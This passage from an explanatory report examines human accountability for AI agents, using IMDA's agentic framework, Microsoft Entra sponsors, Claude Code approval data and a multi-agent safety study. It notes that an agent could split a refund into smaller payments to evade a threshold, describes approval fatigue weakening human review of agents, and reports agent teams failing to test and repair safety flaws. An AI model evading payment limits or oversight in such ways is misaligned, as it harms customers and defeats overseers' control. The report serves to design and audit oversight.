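When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, around 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey could not compare them with similar firms outside the regime. Banks also faced new rules on capital and bonuses after the crisis, which may have changed behaviour too.

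HM Treasury received 58 responses to the government's consultation, many from financial firms. A large majority supported taking the certification rules out of legislation. They saw no clear evidence that the rules improved individual accountability, and several said the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought the rules encouraged accountability among less senior staff. Firms have an interest in less regulation, but a yearly certificate for Priya would indeed do little to prevent the June fault.

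The regime probably has most of its effect before anything goes wrong. A manager who knows her name is on the statement has a reason to ask awkward questions before she approves a system, and her staff have a reason to bring problems to her. This plausibly happens in many banks, though nobody has measured how often it improves a decision about AI.

### Fining the manager or the company

Fines may not deter a company if breaking the rules saves it more than it expects to pay. Suppose Helen's bank can save £2 million a year by not testing the supplier's updates, and this creates a 5 per cent chance each year of a £20 million fine. The expected fine is £1 million a year, so the bank still gains £1 million a year on average. The Mills Review similarly warns that firms racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as "a priced risk rather than a constraint". It suggests that personal accountability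 could discourage this.

Helen would receive little of the £2 million, but she could lose her career. FCA rules also prevent a firm from paying a fine the regulator imposes on an employee. She therefore has good reason to insist on the tests even if her colleagues would accept the risk.

The same fear can make her too cautious. If the model decides faster and makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff, applicants lose out when she delays it for a year to protect herself. They will not know about the delay, and regulators are unlikely to investigate it. The Treasury Committee heard that this may already be happening. That is a good reason to clarify the guidance, but it does not justify removing personal accountability.

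Company penalties have advantages over individual ones. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, about 600 times Abarca's fine, and the bank paid customers £32.7 million in compensation, sums no individual could have paid. A regulator can also penalise a company for a failure caused by bad arrangements between managers who each did a reasonable job. If it could punish only individuals, it might pursue whoever had the most clearly written statement of responsibilities and leave the company's arrangements unchanged.

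For the June fault, the bank should compensate everyone it wrongly refused, whether or not any manager was at fault. A fine on the bank would also be reasonable if it had no process for testing updates. A personal penalty would be fair only if one of the three failed to do something specific. If Priya had warned Martin in May that nobody was testing the updates, and he had done nothing, the FCA would have a strong case against him. If the three had agreed on a sensible test and it had missed the fault, the bank should still pay, but the FCA should take no action against the managers.

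## Singapore's framework: human accountability for AI agents

The bank's credit model only makes a recommendation, so Tom always has a chance to disagree with it. An AI agent can act on its own conclusions. Within seconds, it can read a customer's complaint, look up the order, refund the money and send an email, and it may hand some of those steps to other agents. All of this may be finished before anyone has a chance to approve it.

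In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance for organisations that want to use AI agents. It issued a longer version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In both versions, IMDA states that humans must remain accountable and concedes in the same paragraph that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". If IMDA is right on both points, people will have to be accountable for some agent actions that no human monitored.

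### Four levels of human involvement

A fictional online shop gets 4,000 refund requests a day and uses an agent to settle them. Nadia runs customer service, and Ben is one of her clerks. At five minutes each, reviewing every request would take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 40 people. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and Ben's job would be very different at each one.

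| Level | What the person does | Ben's job |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Approves each look-up, payment and email |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Approves every payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Approves refunds above S$100 |
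| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | Checks some of yesterday's refunds |

Nadia chooses the third level. About 200 requests a day are for more than S$100, so Ben and one colleague can spend five minutes on each. The agent settles the other 3,800 alone.

IMDA's advice on which payments need human approval is not entirely consistent. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, which would cover every refund, but it also gives "a payment above a predefined amount" as an example of a critical step. In practice, the shop sets the threshold by deciding how much it can afford to lose on refunds that nobody reviews.

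A threshold for single payments is also easy to get around. An agent trying to settle a complaint could pay S$240 as three refunds of S$80, so Nadia needs a limit on the total as well. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's collection of case studies, uses such a limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority.

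Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets and access requests, without an engineer. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30 per cent and does not handle the riskiest 10 per cent. A reviewer audits a selection of the automated cases every two weeks.

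This is a sensible way to divide the work, but Dayos is too confident that its automated actions are "fully reversible". If the agent gives an intruder access to confidential files, an engineer can revoke it two weeks later, but the intruder will still have the files.

### Dividing the duties

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for agents among four groups. Leaders decide what the agents are for and set limits on their use. Product teams design, test and monitor them. Security teams set basic protections and look for weaknesses by attacking the system. Users have to follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

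This covers most of the work but does not name anyone. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the shop's leaders can say they approved a reasonable use, the product team can say its tests went well, and the security team can say nobody broke in. Ben never saw the case. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, adds a *use case owner* for its report-writing agents, a role Nadia would hold in the shop. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring appropriate human oversight.

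IMDA also recommends telling people who deal with an agent whom to contact if it malfunctions or if they are unhappy with a decision. This is one of the more useful proposals because it gives customers a way to raise problems, but the contact must be able to reverse the decision.

### An identity and a log for each agent

IMDA proposes that each agent have its own identity, linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the human user is a person who can explain a decision. A link to a supervising agent is useful only if that agent's own record leads to such a person.

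As a rule of thumb, IMDA says users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If Ben can refund at most S$500, an agent acting for him should have the same limit. This rule would not have restrained Amazon's Kiro, which reportedly had the same overly broad permissions as its operator. IMDA therefore also recommends giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and only for a limited time.

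Companies should clearly record these delegations of authority, and the shop could do the same whenever one agent passes a task to another. Suppose Farah asks for a refund because an S$80 lamp never arrived. The agent refuses, and the log reads as follows.

| Time | From | To | Task and limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | Nadia | Refund agent | Settle today's requests; pay up to S$100 each | Accepted |
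| 14:02:10 | Refund agent | Delivery agent | Read the tracking record for order 5518 | Read order 5581: "delivered" |
| 14:02:13 | Refund agent | Email agent | Tell Farah that the shop has refused her refund | Sent |

Anyone who opens the log can see that the delivery agent looked up the wrong order, and the first line leads back to Nadia. But nobody has a reason to open it unless Farah complains. The refusal would not have triggered an approval, because it cost the shop little, was easy to reverse and was not unusual. The S$100 threshold is there to protect the shop's money, so it doesn't protect Farah from a mistaken refusal.

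Nadia could have a clerk check 50 of the 3,800 small requests each day, chosen at random and including refusals, which would take just over four hours. If the same fault affected 300 customers a day, the sample would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them on the first day. If it affected only ten, the chance would be about 12 per cent a day, and the shop might need a week or more to notice.

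Real logs can be harder to read than this one. In Microsoft's Entra, a widely used system for managing accounts and access, the audit logs do not distinguish agents from other kinds of identity by default. Microsoft explains that actions an agent starts from a user account appear as a user's, so an investigator has to look up the account's identifier to find out whether a person or an agent acted.

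### Microsoft's human sponsors

Entra has a stricter rule than IMDA about naming who is accountable. A company cannot create an agent identity without a *sponsor*, who is accountable for the agent's purpose and access, and for deciding whether the company still needs it. Microsoft's "owner" is an optional technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and passwords. Unilever's owner is much closer to Microsoft's sponsor than to Microsoft's owner.

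Sponsors can disable an agent but cannot change its settings. They receive a warning before an agent's time-limited access runs out, and if they do nothing, the agent loses that access. This is better than an annual form that leaves everything running when nobody fills it in.

Microsoft describes how responsibility for an agent passes automatically to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the company. This prevents the agent's owner from being someone who works elsewhere, but the manager may inherit a dozen agents she has never heard of. The Open University requires people to confirm that they accept the role, which would be a useful addition.

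The rule has a larger gap, because the sponsor doesn't have to be one person. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes the sponsor as a human user, but Entra also accepts a group and gives every member a sponsor's rights. Entra would let a company make its 60-person customer service team the sponsor of the refund agent. If a user creates an agent through an application without choosing a sponsor, that user normally becomes the sponsor, even though they may not be the right person.

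Even a well-chosen sponsor is accountable for the agent's existence and access, but not for the agent's decision about Farah's refund. Nadia could renew the agent's access every six months, on time and for good reasons, without ever reading a decision it made.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

When an action needs a person's approval, IMDA wants the request to be short and clear and to show the risk. For high-risk actions, a company can require a written reason for approving as well as for rejecting, unlike at Tom's bank, where only disagreeing takes extra work. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

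The January version told companies to audit regularly whether human oversight was working, but gave little detail on how. In May, IMDA added two indicators. A low override rate may mean that people are approving everything automatically, and very short response times may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the US company Anthropic, used to ask for permission before many of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve, so the high rate does not necessarily mean that users are careless.

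The approval rate is a weak measure of how carefully a reviewer works. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects exactly those 30. A careless one rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one dangerous request. Both approve 97 per cent, so an auditor who saw only their approval rates could not tell them apart.

Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. They may pay more attention to a plan than to a command that comes after dozens of others, which would be a reason to put more checkpoints at the planning stage. But people also reject plans because they have changed their minds or want a different design, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

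Better evidence of careless review comes from a coding study for which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

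The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files may well do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to its product. Since August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used *auto mode* by default. In this mode, an automated classifier blocks actions it judges dangerous. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The comparison does not count safe commands that the classifier would have blocked by mistake.

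Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

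The best audit of Ben's reviews would be a small version of the experiment. Nadia could slip ten invalid claims a month into his queue, such as a photo of a broken vase from a customer who bought a chair, and count how many he rejects. She could also check his response times, since nobody can assess a S$400 refund in two seconds, though a slow response wouldn't prove that he had reviewed the claim carefully.

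### When agents leave safety to each other

Auto mode uses one AI system to check another, and IMDA likewise suggests using agents to monitor other agents. Whether this works depends partly on how the company divides the work between agents. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Both agents may follow their instructions perfectly and still leave a customer without a promised refund.

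In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that behave safely alone also do so in a team. In one task, they asked the agents for a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and spending too much.

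In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, one agent acted as project manager and split the work among eight coding agents, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. For two other models the drop was about 35 points, and for the remaining two it was 5 points or less.

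The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Agents tended to keep to their own part of the work. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the average gap across the five models fell from 24 points to 4. This is a fairly pure case of diffuse responsibility, because the agents had no careers to protect and no colleagues to blame.

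Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety, which is close to IBM's guidance for human developers, did not reliably help either. Naming one coder as *safety lead*, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results.

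The explanation had less support in a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between popular articles and accurate ones. Teams again did worse, but Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points, and the agents' failure to test and repair explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only five Anthropic models and used one of them to classify the agents' behaviour. A safety lead may therefore not be worth 26 points in a refund system.

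The study still gives Nadia a good reason to make one agent responsible for whether the shop treats each customer correctly overall, and to let it stop the other agents. This safety lead may make harm less likely, but it cannot take her place, because it will not lose its job or reputation and has no personal stake in an investigation. A person still has to explain why the shop relied on it.

### Answering for limits set in advance

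Nadia set the rules at eight in the morning, and at two in the afternoon the agent refused Farah's refund request, which Nadia never saw. The shop could still reasonably argue that a human is accountable for the decision. If 40 clerks handled the refunds, Nadia would not see most of their decisions either, and nobody would think this excused her from answering for how her department worked.

The comparison overlooks that a human clerk who refused Farah could explain what he had looked at, and that his manager could retrain or discipline him. With an agent, there is no such person between Nadia and the customer. The agent can produce an explanation, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully describe why it acted. Nadia therefore has to answer for more than she would with human staff, and may understand less about each case.

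She can properly answer for the S$100 threshold, the choice of agents, the daily sample and what she did when the sample revealed a fault. She should also be able to say roughly how many mistakes she expected. If she accepted an error rate of 1 per cent, she expected about 38 mistakes a day in the 3,800 small requests. Her manager can ask why she thought 38 was tolerable and, if the real number was 300, why she let the system keep running. These questions are about her own conduct and she may face consequences, so they fit Bovens's definition of accountability.

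But Nadia did not decide Farah's case. She did not know about it and could not change the decision before the refusal went out. The shop can truthfully say that a named person is accountable for its refund system, but it should not claim that a person made or reviewed each decision. The ICO would not count setting up a tool beforehand as meaningful involvement in the tool's later decisions.

For an S$80 lamp, this is probably good enough, provided Farah can reach Ben and he can read the log and pay her without asking anyone. It would not be good enough for refusing someone medical treatment, because a correction may come too late. IMDA suggests human approval for final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare and law. If a company says it cannot afford to have people review such decisions properly, that is a reason not to give them to an agent.
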